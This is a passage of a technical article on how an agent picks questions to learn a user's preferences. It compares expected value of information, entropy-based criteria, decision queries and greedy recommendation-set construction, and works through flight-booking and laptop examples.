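| Polytree: a network with no loops | at least as hard as for naive Bayes | NP^PP-complete | NP^PP-hard |

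The classes in the table correspond to questions about logical formulas. A typical NP problem is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true. #P problems involve counting the settings that do, and PP problems involve deciding whether more than half do. A typical NP^PP problem is to decide whether some of the variables can be set so that the formula is true for more than half the settings of the rest. The agent's situation is similar because it chooses its questions but has to average over the answers. Krause and Guestrin also prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the value of a set in a naive Bayes model to within any factor. For general networks, Chen and colleagues prove that the valuation is complete for PP^PP, which contains every class in the table.

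The chain result shows how much computation the right structure can save. With 100 two-valued variables and a budget of 10 observations, there are about 17 trillion sets and many more sequences. Krause and Guestrin's algorithm finds the best sequence with about 130 million evaluations, going by the leading term of their formula. In their example, a sensor takes temperature readings over time, and each reading depends mainly on the ones just before and after it. A user's answers about price, safety and transport have no such natural order.

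When each question can depend on earlier answers, the agent has to choose a query tree, which specifies the next question for each possible sequence of answers. With 100 yes/no questions and five rounds, a tree contains 31 questions, so there are 100³¹, or 10⁶², possible trees. Working backwards from the last round avoids listing them all, but there are still 200⁵, or 320 billion, sequences of questions and answers, and the agent has to solve a planning problem at the end of each.

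Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that it is NP-complete to find the decision tree that identifies an unknown object with the fewest tests on average, even when every test gives a correct yes/no answer. This matches query selection when users are truthful, each type of user needs a different decision, and another question is always worth asking until the agent knows the type. With four equally likely types, questions that split them evenly identify the user in two steps, while questions that each single out one type take 2.25 steps on average. Comparing two given trees like this is easy, but finding the best one is hard when there are many types and the available questions split them in irregular ways.

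The problem is in NP if users answer without mistakes. Each useful question separates some user types from others, so the tree of questions never needs more leaves than there are types, which makes it small enough to check in polynomial time. If users make mistakes, the same type can reach many different leaves, and the tree may become exponentially large.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved a stronger result in 1987 for POMDPs, the general model that treats questions as actions. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all the classes mentioned so far. They also showed that, even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent probably cannot store an optimal policy in a form that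 it can follow quickly. This is a problem for Boutilier's plan to do the heavy computation before any user arrives, though it does not rule out good approximate policies. Their proof uses a hidden state that can change from step to step, so it does not establish that the problem is equally hard when the hidden state is a user's fixed preferences.

### Which results still stand

The hardness of maximum coverage, Feige's limit and Hyafil and Rivest's theorem rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P and NP are different. That assumption is also enough for the results about larger classes, because a polynomial-time algorithm for their hardest problems would also solve everything in NP in polynomial time. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, so all of these results stand.

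Some sharper claims are no longer supported because they relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n variables satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published algorithms that disproved it. Anthropic's algorithm, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also counts the settings that satisfy the formula.

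Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists some of the affected results, including one that matters for short menus. If the hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could have found a clique of size k among n people much faster than exhaustive search, which takes nᵏ steps. More exactly, the power of n in the number of steps would have had to grow in proportion to k. The Facebook construction turns a search for k friends into a choice of k options from n, so the same bound would have applied to menus. That bound was the main reason to think that an agent choosing five or six options could not do much better than trying every combination.

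The bound may still be true, since disproving an assumption does not disprove what people derived from it. The new algorithm does not offer a faster way to choose a menu. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The algorithm is also useless in practice, even for 3-SAT. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is the same as exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

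### What this means for everyday cases

A hardness result describes how the time needed for the worst cases grows with their size, so a particular problem of moderate size may still be quick to solve. In the earlier example of choosing 4 options out of 100, suppose the agent represents its belief by 1,000 equally likely types of user and has a table of each option's value to each type. To score a menu, it finds the value of the best of the four options for each type and averages these values. Scoring all 3,921,225 menus takes about 16 billion look-ups, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a minute. For menus of ten, the same method would take more than five years at a billion look-ups per second.

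Exact algorithms can also avoid checking many of the possible observations. Chen and colleagues' algorithm calculates the probability that an agent would make the same decision after observing more variables. If that probability is 1, the observations have no value. The algorithm goes through the possible observations one variable at a time and stops exploring a branch when nothing further along it could change the decision. On a model built from chess data, with 30 variables to observe and 1.6 billion combinations of values, it took about 15 seconds, while trying every combination did not finish within the 20-minute limit. On random networks of 100 variables, 25 of which were to be observed, it solved more than 70 per cent of cases within two hours, while trying every combination solved none. It was fastest when the agent's belief was far from the point at which its decision would change.

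In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that a new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the solvers people already use, even though those solvers have no comparable worst-case guarantee. He adds that few practical problems outside code-breaking still seem to require P = NP to solve.

These savings depend on the agent being able to look up or quickly calculate what a decision is worth. If each planning problem takes a second to solve and each of the 3,921,225 menus requires solving four, comparing the menus still takes six months. The agent then needs a way to rank questions without planning for each one. A common choice is to rank them by how much uncertainty it expects each one to remove.

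## Why not ask whatever removes the most uncertainty?

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from the theory of Shannon's that Howard criticised for considering only probabilities. If X is something the agent is unsure about, the entropy of X is:

H(X) = −Σ Pr(X = x) · log Pr(X = x), summed over every possible x

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of X, and for a given number of possibilities it is highest when all of them are equally likely. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because the agent can already predict it fairly well.

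The information gain of a query is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce this entropy:

IG(q; X) = H(X) − Σ Pr(q = j) · H(X | q = j), summed over the answers j

This has the same form as the formula for EVOI, with entropy in place of the value of the best decision. It can't be negative either, because although a surprising answer may leave the agent less sure than before, answers never increase its uncertainty on average.

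Information gain is attractive because computing it often takes no planning. The agent that would need 33 minutes to compare 1,000 yes/no questions by EVOI can compare them by information gain almost at once, because it only has to update its belief for each of the 2,000 possible answers.

### Uncertainty about what?

The uncertainty can be about the user's preferences, ω, or about which decision is best for the user. A question that reduces the first may not reduce the second. In an example of Cohn's, an agent recommending homes in Boston is very unsure how the user feels about high altitudes. Asking her would remove a lot of uncertainty about her preferences but none about which home is best for her, since altitude is not a relevant factor in choosing between Boston homes.

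To measure uncertainty about the decision, the agent finds the best decision for each type of user and adds up the probabilities of the types that share it. The entropy of this distribution over decisions is the decision entropy. Finding the best decisions takes planning, but the agent can solve the problem for each type once, before any user arrives, and reuse the solutions for every question. It usually can't do this for EVOI. After an answer, the agent is still unsure of the user's type, and the best compromise across the possible types may not be the best decision for any one of them, so it may not be among the stored solutions.

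Decision entropy solves the problem with the altitude question, but it does not help in the flight example. The user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, so the seat question yields 1 bit. She needs a refund with probability 0.1, so the refund question yields 0.47 bits. Both kinds of entropy give these figures, because each of the four types of user has a different best booking. An agent that maximises either kind of information gain therefore asks the seat question, which is worth 0.5, instead of the refund question, which is worth 8.

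Entropy depends only on how evenly the probability is spread, so it doesn't reflect that a wrong seat loses the user 1 point while a missing refund loses her a net 80. If the right seat were worth only 0.01, the seat question would still yield 1 bit, but its EVOI would be 0.005. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses a problem with this structure to prove that, for any fraction, however small, the most informative option can have less than that fraction of the best available value. The paper is about programs choosing which computation to run before they commit to an answer, but the mathematics is the same for questions. Cohn's example, which is meant to show this failure, doesn't work as printed because the useful question also removes more decision entropy than the useless one (0.64 nats against 0.46).

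### How often the two measures disagree

A proof that things can go arbitrarily wrong does not show how often they do. *Beyond Information Seeking* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures on simulated patients, each with one of nine diseases whose symptoms overlapped. One rule chose the question expected to reduce entropy the most. The other chose the question expected to most reduce the loss from the final diagnosis, where a mistake about the most severe disease counted three times as much as a mistake about the mildest.

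They applied both rules to the same 2,000 partly completed interviews. In 11.4 per cent of them, each rule chose a question that was better by its own measure and worse by the other's. On average, the entropy rule's questions still achieved about 90 per cent of the reduction in loss that the other rule's did (0.081 against 0.090). This failure is much milder than the one in the flight example, as one might expect when the most serious mistake is three times as bad as the least serious, rather than eighty times.

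The small differences added up over a whole interview. Li and colleagues trained copies of a small language model to imitate each rule. The entropy version missed 6.45 per cent of severe cases, while the version that took severity into account missed 4.55 per cent and asked only 0.14 more questions per patient. When both had to ask exactly one question, the entropy version missed slightly fewer severe cases (37.0 per cent against 38.5). With ten questions, the entropy version missed slightly more.

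A third version also chose questions by the expected loss from the final diagnosis, but treated all mistakes as equally bad. In the one training run that included all three versions, it missed 6.9 per cent of severe cases, compared with 6.45 per cent for entropy and 4.35 per cent for the version with severity weights. In that run, scoring questions by their effect on the diagnosis helped only when the scores accounted for how serious each mistake was.

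### The case for entropy

Information gain is exactly the right measure for one task. In this task, the agent's final decision is to state a probability for each possible value of X, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the true value. The agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its honest belief, and that loss is then H(X). Tuisov shows that the EVOI of a question in this case equals its information gain. A weather forecaster might face this task, but an agent that has to book a flight does not, because it must commit to one booking.

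Information gain also limits how valuable a question can be. Let L be the largest possible loss from a wrong decision, and measure information in nats. If the loss depends only on X and on what the agent does, then:

EVOI(q) ≤ L · √(IG(q; X) / 2)

This is because an answer that barely changes the agent's probabilities can barely change what it expects from any decision. In the flight example, the worst booking is 81 points worse than the best one for the same user, so L is 81. The bound is 47.7 for the seat question and 32.7 for the refund question, far above their actual values of 0.5 and 8. It is more useful for ruling questions out. Once the agent knows that the refund question is worth 8, it can discard any question that yields less than 0.028 bits without planning, such as a yes/no question that 998 in 1,000 users would answer the same way.

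The amount of information a question yields puts an upper bound on its value, but even a question that yields a lot of information may be worth nothing.

### Cohn's bound on the remaining loss

Cohn examines a rule that he calls Maximum Expected Decision Entropy Reduction, or MEDER. The agent asks the question that is expected to remove the most decision entropy. He notes that the idea is not new, but he adds a guarantee. If H is the decision entropy in nats, and Vmax and Vmin are the highest and lowest values that any decision could have for any user, then the loss the agent should expect from acting now, compared with knowing exactly what the user wants, satisfies:

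expected loss ≤ (1 − e^(−H)) · (Vmax − Vmin)

To prove the bound, let p be the probability of the decision that is most likely to be best. The entropy H is an average of −log of the probabilities, and none of these terms is smaller than −log p, so H is at least −log p and p is at least e^(−H). If the agent picks the decision most likely to be best, it is wrong with probability at most 1 − e^(−H), and when it is wrong it loses at most the whole range of values. The agent actually picks the decision with the highest expected value, so its expected loss is no larger. The same bound holds on average after a question, if H is the decision entropy the agent expects to have left.

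When H is zero, the loss is also zero. If one of the allowed questions would settle which decision is best, MEDER chooses it, and no question could be better. But such a question is rarely available. Cohn remarks that asking the user to pick from every possible decision is essentially asking her to program the agent.

When some uncertainty will remain, the bound can favour the wrong question. Values in the flight example run from −100 to 1, a range of 101, which gives these figures:

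| The agent asks about | Decision entropy left (nats) | Bound on the loss | Actual expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 | 64.5 | 8.5 |
| The seat | 0.33 | 28.0 | 8.0 |
| The refund | 0.69 | 50.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that follows MEDER more than halves the bound but hardly reduces the loss. The bound covers the worst case, in which every remaining mistake loses the full 101 points, so a wrong seat counts as much as a missing refund. The bound is a reason to reduce decision entropy when the agent knows nothing about which of its mistakes are worse, or knows that they are all about equally bad.

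MEDER did reasonably well in Cohn's simulations with Boston homes, where no single feature dominated the way the refund does. When the agent could ask about only a few homes, MEDER was nearly as good as the best of the approximate methods he tested, but it fell behind as that number grew. Cohn's explanation is that with more questions to choose from, one is more likely to bear closely on the few decisions that matter most, and an agent trying to reduce its uncertainty about all 15 possible recommendations may pass over it.

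### When there is little time to think

An agent with limited time can score a few questions by EVOI or a great many by entropy. Cohn, Durfee and Singh tested this trade-off in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011). Their agents asked simulated users what they would do in a given situation. One agent chose the situation by EVOI. The other used Active Sampling, an earlier method that picks the situation where the agent is least sure what the user would do. Active Sampling does not account for how likely the agent is to reach that situation, or how much harm a wrong action would do there.

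The first test, Puddle World, was a grid of 441 squares with two special regions, each of which could be a goal or a puddle to avoid. There were 2,500 possibilities for what the user wanted. The agent started in a corner and asked up to five questions. How far ahead it had to look depended on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | EVOI was better throughout; Active Sampling was about as good as asking at random |
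| 0.9 | EVOI was better for questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | The gap narrowed, and Active Sampling was ahead after questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | EVOI was better again |

With a low discount factor, only the first few steps matter, and the EVOI agent asked about squares near its starting point. With a very high discount factor, the agent will spend so long at the goal that crossing a puddle on the way hardly matters, so it asked about the area around the goal. Active Sampling spread its questions evenly in both cases. At 0.99, neither area clearly mattered more, and even coverage worked well. The EVOI agent always had the best first question, as it must when the calculation is exact and the model is right. It could still lose later because it chose each question as if it were the last.

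Cohn later proved a bound for asking about the situation with the most uncertain action. It resembles the bound for MEDER but is multiplied by the number of preferences the user might have. In Puddle World that number is 2,500, so the bound is useful only when the entropy in every square is below about 0.0004 nats. The evidence for Active Sampling therefore comes from experiments.

The second test was a driving task with infinitely many possible situations, so neither agent could consider every question. Each drew questions at random and scored as many as it could in the time allowed. Active Sampling scored each question about 200 times faster because it didn't have to work out a new driving policy for every possible answer. It found better questions than EVOI when given less than about three seconds. With more time, EVOI found better ones, while Active Sampling stopped improving. Active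 Sampling had already found questions with very uncertain answers, and scoring more questions didn't help it find more useful ones.

Cohn and colleagues then combined the two methods. Their hybrid draws 16 questions at random, ranks them by Active Sampling, and calculates EVOI for as many as time allows, starting from the top. It did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit. In a longer test, each method had about two seconds per question, enough for Active Sampling to score 400 questions, for EVOI to score two, or for the hybrid to pick the two most promising out of 16 and score those by EVOI. The hybrid did best, and an agent that used EVOI alone needed twice as long per question to overtake it. Even with that extra time, the EVOI agent was behind for the first two questions.

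If the filter passes a fixed number of questions, the hybrid is efficient under Cohn's definition, because the amount of planning does not grow with the number of allowed questions. But it has no guarantee about the quality of the question it chooses. Suppose a travel agent's list includes ten questions like the one about seats, on matters such as meals and boarding order, each with two equally likely answers and almost nothing at stake. If the filter passes only ten questions, these will take every place, and the agent will never calculate what the refund question is worth.

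### Noisy answers, and decisions still to come

It is also a mistake to look for the question whose answer is hardest to predict. *BED-LLM* (2025), which describes a system for language models, has the example of an agent that wants to learn about someone's taste in films and asks about ice cream. The agent has no idea what the answer will be, but whatever it is, it will learn nothing about films. An equivalent way of writing information gain makes the difference clear:

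IG(q; ω) = H(answer) − Σ ψ(ω) · H(answer | ω), summed over every ω

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the user's preferences. For the ice cream question the two are equal, so the information gain is zero. The same happens when a user has to compare two options that she finds almost equally good. Her answer is close to random, and the agent should not count that randomness as a reason to ask the question.

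*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses this formula to choose questions for the designer of an AI system. A designer usually writes a reward function, which scores the system's behaviour, and adjusts it until the system behaves well in the cases she has tried. In the paper's example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She penalises high prices and stopovers, and the assistant correctly picks a non-stop flight for $7. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, but she doesn't notice because the omission doesn't affect the choice among these flights. The next time it shops, the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid $3 more to avoid.

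Their method offers Alice a small set of reward functions and asks which one leads to the best result. To find out how she feels about overnight flights, it offers one that would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 flight, which the assistant already knows is the best available. The question therefore has an EVOI of zero for today's purchase, but it is valuable because Alice will use the assistant again, with different flights to choose from.

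This is probably the best practical argument for reducing uncertainty about preferences. In principle, EVOI can cover the same case if "decision" means a plan for every set of flights the assistant may ever see. But the agent would then need to know which sets are likely and plan for all of them to calculate the value of a single question. For questions like Alice's, which offer a short list of reward functions, Mindermann and colleagues avoided planning while choosing what to ask. They worked out in advance how the system would behave under each of 100 reward functions, and built the lists from those. They also tried questions that ask the designer to set the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. These questions were not limited to the 100 reward functions, but choosing one involved planning, which took up to a few seconds per question.

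The experiments used sets of 100 flights with 20 features each, and a navigation task, with a million possible reward functions for the user. In 100 new environments that had played no part in the questions, questions chosen by information gain led to substantially better choices than random questions. Building each set of five options greedily, one at a time, worked as well as searching through 10,000 random sets. However, the users were simulated and made mistakes in exactly the way that the agent's response model assumed. The subtraction in the formula discounts noise correctly only if that model is accurate.

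### Information about the differences that matter

An agent with a single task can ignore uncertainty that doesn't affect that task. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four steps, and either of two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. A robot that tries to learn all of the person's tastes equally well asks four questions instead of two.

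Lindner and colleagues' method first draws several possible reward functions from the agent's belief and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks the question that gives the most information about that difference. They considered choosing questions to identify the best policy instead, which would be close to MEDER. They rejected this partly because it is too hard to compute and partly because it does not matter which of two policies is better if they are almost equally good.

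The method would choose correctly in the flight example, but this depends on Lindner and colleagues modeling values with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. A window seat at the cheap fare is better than an aisle seat at the refundable fare by 21 or 19 if the user needs no refund, and worse by 79 or 81 if she does. The plain entropy of these four numbers ignores how far apart they are, and by that measure the seat question would still come first. With Gaussian distributions, however, more entropy means more variance, which does depend on how far apart the numbers are. The variance of the difference is 901. Asking about the seat reduces it to 900, and asking about the refund reduces it to 1.

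In their tests, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, learning from 20 ratings of short clips of its behaviour. The table gives the average shortfall from the best policy for two types of robot:

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
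| Lindner and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by ordinary information gain was no better than choosing them at random, because most of the questions were about parts of the corridor that didn't matter for improving the policy. The new method's advantage was smaller in some other tests. In a driving simulator the two criteria gave similar results, and on a set of standard movement tasks the new method was better on average but worse than random questions on a few.

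It also lost much of the computational saving that makes entropy attractive. A run in the corridor took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, because the agent had to keep finding new candidate policies. Finding them only once, at the start, cut this to between 10 and 20 hours, but the shortfall rose to 7.6 and 12. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward function learned this way may work poorly in a different environment, because it can leave some preferences unknown, as when the robot in their example never finds out whether the person likes pears.

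### Which criterion to use

An agent should use EVOI if it has one decision to make, knows how bad its mistakes would be and has time to plan for each possible answer. This matters more when the stakes differ widely. If there are too many questions to evaluate this way, the hybrid is a sensible compromise, and the agent should let as many questions through the filter as it has time to evaluate. Information gain about preferences suits an agent that will use what it learns for many decisions it can't yet foresee, like Alice's assistant. If the task is fixed but computing exact EVOI is impractical, the agent can choose questions about the differences in value between good policies, though this takes some planning.

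Cohn adds that an agent can't calculate EVOI when its model gives only the probability that each decision is best, with no estimate of how much better it is than the others. Reducing decision entropy is then a reasonable aim even though it ignores the stakes, because the agent has no information about them.

An agent that chooses questions by information gain also needs a way to decide when to stop asking. *QUIVER* (2026), a system for design problems with several competing objectives, uses estimated information gain to decide whether to ask a person to compare two outcomes or to adjust one objective. It treats an adjustment as 1.15 times the burden of a comparison, so it asks for one only if the expected information gain is at least 15 per cent higher. This rule selects the type of question, but it doesn't determine whether either type is worth the person's time. Similarly, the agent can't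 decide whether to ask the seat question just from knowing that it provides one bit.

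## Which question would the agent ask if it could ask anything?

EVOI and information gain both rank the questions on a given list, but the best question on the list may be much worse than one that nobody thought to include. A designer can check for this by working out what the agent would ask if it could ask anything.

If the number of possible answers is unlimited too, the agent should ask the user which decision is best. Cohn points out that no question is worth more, but the user would have to look through every decision to answer it, which isn't feasible with thousands of homes.

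Cohn therefore fixes only the number of possible answers, k, as a rough measure of how much effort a question takes to answer. The agent can ask for a comparison, a threshold, a fact about the user's plans, or anything else with k possible answers. There are infinitely many such questions, but the agent needs to consider only one kind.

### Why decision queries are enough

Cohn and colleagues proved that the agent loses nothing by considering only decision queries, which ask the user to pick the best of k decisions. Whatever the agent believes and whatever decisions are open to it, some decision query has an EVOI at least as high as that of any other question with k answers. The hardness proof for menus used a special case of this result, in which each decision either satisfied a user or didn't. Their general proof sorted users by how they rank the decisions. Cohn's dissertation gives a shorter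 proof that needs only a fact about averages.

Take any query q with k answers, and let u_j be the agent's best decision after answer j. The expected value after asking is:

Σ Pr(q = j) · EU(u_j, ψ | q = j) = Σ ψ(ω) · [ Σ Pr(q = j | ω) · v(u_j, ω) ]

The left side adds up the outcomes answer by answer, and the right side adds up the same outcomes user by user, with the sum over answers inside the brackets. A user of type ω gives each answer j with some probability and then gets u_j, so the bracket is a weighted average of what the k decisions are worth to her. An average can't exceed the largest number in it. If the agent shows her u_1 to u_k and lets her choose, she gets the decision worth most to her. The decision query is therefore at least as good as q for every type of user, and so on average.

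In the flight example, the agent that asks "Will you need a refund?" books a window seat either way, at the refundable fare if the answer is yes and the cheap fare if it is no. The matching decision query offers the user those two bookings and is also worth 8. There are six possible pairs of bookings. Four combine a cheap fare with a refundable one, and each is worth 8. The other two reveal only which seat she wants, and each is worth 0.5. So no possible yes/no question is worth more than 8 to this agent.

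The plain question about refunds is just as good here as the best decision query and probably easier to answer, so the theorem is no reason to replace it. The theorem is more useful for showing that no question with the same number of answers can be more valuable than the best decision query. A designer who has found that query can then judge whether it is worth adding more questions to the list.

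The proof assumes that the user can compare the k decisions and correctly picks the best one for her. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored how people would understand such questions. The theorem also covers only a single question. If the agent can ask several in a row, the best plan may need questions that are not decision queries.

### The best question is also the best recommendation

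The agent now has to find the best menu of k decisions. To calculate a menu's value as a question, it still has to solve a planning problem for each option the user might pick, because the best decision after a pick may not be the option she picked. For example, if the agent asks her to choose between a window and an aisle seat, both at the refundable fare, it will then book the seat she chose at the cheap fare.

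Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, had already found a way to avoid this step. They were studying recommender systems, which often show a user several products at once. A menu of products can serve as a question, whose purpose is to improve a later recommendation. It can also serve as a recommendation, in which case the user simply takes the product she likes best. Its value as a recommendation is the expected utility of selection, or EUS:

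EUS(S) = Σ ψ(ω) · max over u in S of v(u, ω)

This formula involves only the options on the menu S, so the agent doesn't have to search through all its other decisions.

The menu's value as a question is the expected value after the user answers. An example with four laptops shows that this can differ greatly from the menu's EUS. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) takes the example from earlier work by Price and Messinger. The user is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life.

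| Laptop | Value to the video editor | Value to the executive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |

Any pair of laptops makes a perfect question, because the two users would always choose differently. The answer tells the agent which user it has, so it can then recommend a laptop worth 1. As a set of recommendations, laptops 1 and 4 have an EUS of 1. Laptops 2 and 3 have the highest expected values individually, but their EUS is only 0.6 because both are compromises.

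A good question can therefore be a poor recommendation. But Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the menu with the highest EUS is always a best question among menus of its size. EPU(S), or expected posterior utility, denotes the value of menu S as a question. The proof has two parts.

- EPU(S) is at least EUS(S), because the agent can always give the user what she picked, and will do something else only if that is better.
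- Let T(S) be the menu of decisions the agent would make after each possible pick from S. Then EUS(T(S)) is at least EPU(S), by the same argument about averages that proves Cohn's theorem.

Now let S* be the menu with the highest EUS. For any other menu S of the same size:

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*)

No menu is a better question than S*. When S is S*, all four quantities are equal, so the agent can do no better than give the user exactly what she picks from S*. Together with Cohn's theorem, this means that no question with k answers is more valuable than the menu with the highest EUS.

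When a recommender is about to show one menu, the same menu is best both for pleasing the user now and for learning about her preferences. The system therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether she will take a product and leave or go on to another round. Showing the products with the highest individual scores, as many systems do, can fail at both.

The equivalence also saves computation. An agent that chooses 4 options out of 100, for 1,000 equally likely types of user, can score each menu with 4,000 look-ups, as in the earlier example. If it valued the menus as questions, it would have to evaluate all 100 options for every type, because any of them might be the best decision after an answer. That would take 100,000 look-ups per menu, or about 390 billion for all the menus instead of 16 billion. The saving is much larger when each planning problem is slow to solve, because once the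 values are in a table, the agent can compare menus by EUS without solving any planning problems.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report how long each approach took on two sets of options:

| Method | 187 options | 506 options |
|---|---|---|
| Value every menu as a question | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Value every menu as a recommendation | 405 seconds | 2 days |
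| Greedy construction | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Switching to EUS made exhaustive search about four to seven times faster. The general analysis gives a far greater saving, proportional to the number of options. The measured saving was probably smaller because each option's value was a weighted sum of its features. An agent can therefore average the weights once after each answer and use those averages to score every option, which left little planning to avoid. Most of the improvement in the table comes from not trying every menu.

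### Building the menu one option at a time

Greedy construction starts with the decision that has the highest expected value. It then adds whichever option raises EUS the most, and repeats this until the menu has k options. In the flight example it produces these menus:

| Option added | EUS of the menu | EVOI of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Window, cheap fare | −9.5 | 0 |
| Window, refundable | −1.5 | 8 |
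| Aisle, cheap fare | −1.05 | 8.45 |
| Aisle, refundable | −1 | 8.5 |

Each option adds less than the one before. This follows from a property of EUS called submodularity, which is a precise form of diminishing returns. A function f of menus is submodular if, whenever a menu S is part of a larger menu L, adding an option u to S raises f by at least as much as adding it to L:

f(S with u) − f(S) ≥ f(L with u) − f(L)

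EUS has this property because it holds for each type of user. If the best option already on the menu is worth m to a user, adding u gains her v(u, ω) − m if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. Adding other options to the menu first can't lower m, so it can't increase her gain from u. EUS averages over users, so its gain from u can't increase either. For example, adding the cheap aisle booking to a menu that contains only the cheap window booking raises EUS by 0.5. If the menu also contains the refundable window booking, the increase is 0.45, because a user who needs a refund already has a better option.

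To build a menu of four out of 100 options, the greedy method scores 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 menus instead of all 3,921,225 possible menus. If the agent remembers the best value so far for each of the 1,000 types, each score takes 1,000 look-ups, so the total is 394,000. A menu of ten takes 955,000 look-ups, whereas trying every menu of ten would take years.

Submodularity allows a further shortcut, called lazy evaluation. An option's gain never increases as the menu grows, so its gain from an earlier round is an upper limit on its gain now. The agent sorts the options by their old gains and recalculates from the top. It can stop once the highest recalculated gain exceeds the next option's old gain, because no remaining option can beat it. Viappiani and Boutilier found that after the first round this often leaves very few options to check.

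Greedy construction can miss the best menu. In the laptop example, it starts with laptop 2 or 3, because these have the highest expected value. If it starts with laptop 2, it adds laptop 4, for an EUS of 0.8. It never finds the best pair, laptops 1 and 4, because it can't remove the compromise laptop it added first.

Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration can fix this. It replaces a menu S with T(S), the decisions the agent would make after each possible pick, and repeats the step until EUS stops rising. A user who picks laptop 2 over laptop 4 must be the video editor, so the agent replaces laptop 2 with laptop 1, which gives the best menu. In another of their examples, with five options, the first round replaced a pair worth 0.521 with one worth 0.654, and the second reached the best pair, worth 0.674.

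The steps never lower EUS when users answer truthfully, but they can stop too early. For example, they never change a menu that contains only the agent's current best decision, because offering a single option teaches the agent nothing. Viappiani and Boutilier avoid this by starting with the current best decision and adding the favourites of randomly drawn types of user. They skip any type who would be just as happy with something already on the menu.

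The experiments used 187 rented homes from a student housing database and simulated users whose preferences came from the same distribution as the agent's initial belief. For each question, the agent offered the pair of homes that seemed best given the answers so far. Greedy construction did almost as well as exhaustive search, and the agent found the user's best home after about 10 to 15 questions. Query iteration did somewhat worse. With menus of three, an agent that always offered the three homes with the highest expected value did poorly in the early rounds and then caught up with query iteration. These results are good evidence for greedy construction when the response model and the initial belief are right, as they were in this simulation.

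### What the greedy guarantee covers

In 1978 Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a guarantee for greedy construction that applies to any submodular function, provided that the empty set is worth zero and adding an element never lowers the value. For EUS, these conditions hold if users answer truthfully and no decision has a negative value for anyone. The greedy menu's EUS is then at least this share of the best possible:

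1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

The proof tracks the gap between the current menu's EUS and that of the best menu. Adding all k options of the best menu would close the gap. By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. The greedy method picks the option with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much. Each step therefore leaves at most (k − 1)/k of the gap, and after k steps at most ((k − 1)/k)^k of the initial gap remains. The initial gap is the whole EUS of the best menu, because an empty menu counts as zero.

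For a choice between two options the guarantee is 75 per cent, and it falls towards 63 per cent as k grows. Cohn and colleagues apply these percentages to EVOI, which is a mistake. The following example has four equally likely types of user and three decisions:

| Decision | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −10 | −0.01 | −10 | −4.75 |
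| C | −10 | 1 | −10 | −0.01 | −4.75 |

The agent must offer the user a menu of two options. Without asking, it would choose A, which is worth 0, so a menu's EVOI is its expected value after the answer. The greedy method starts with A and adds B or C. If it adds B, user 1 picks B and gains 1 while everyone else picks A, so the EVOI is 0.25.

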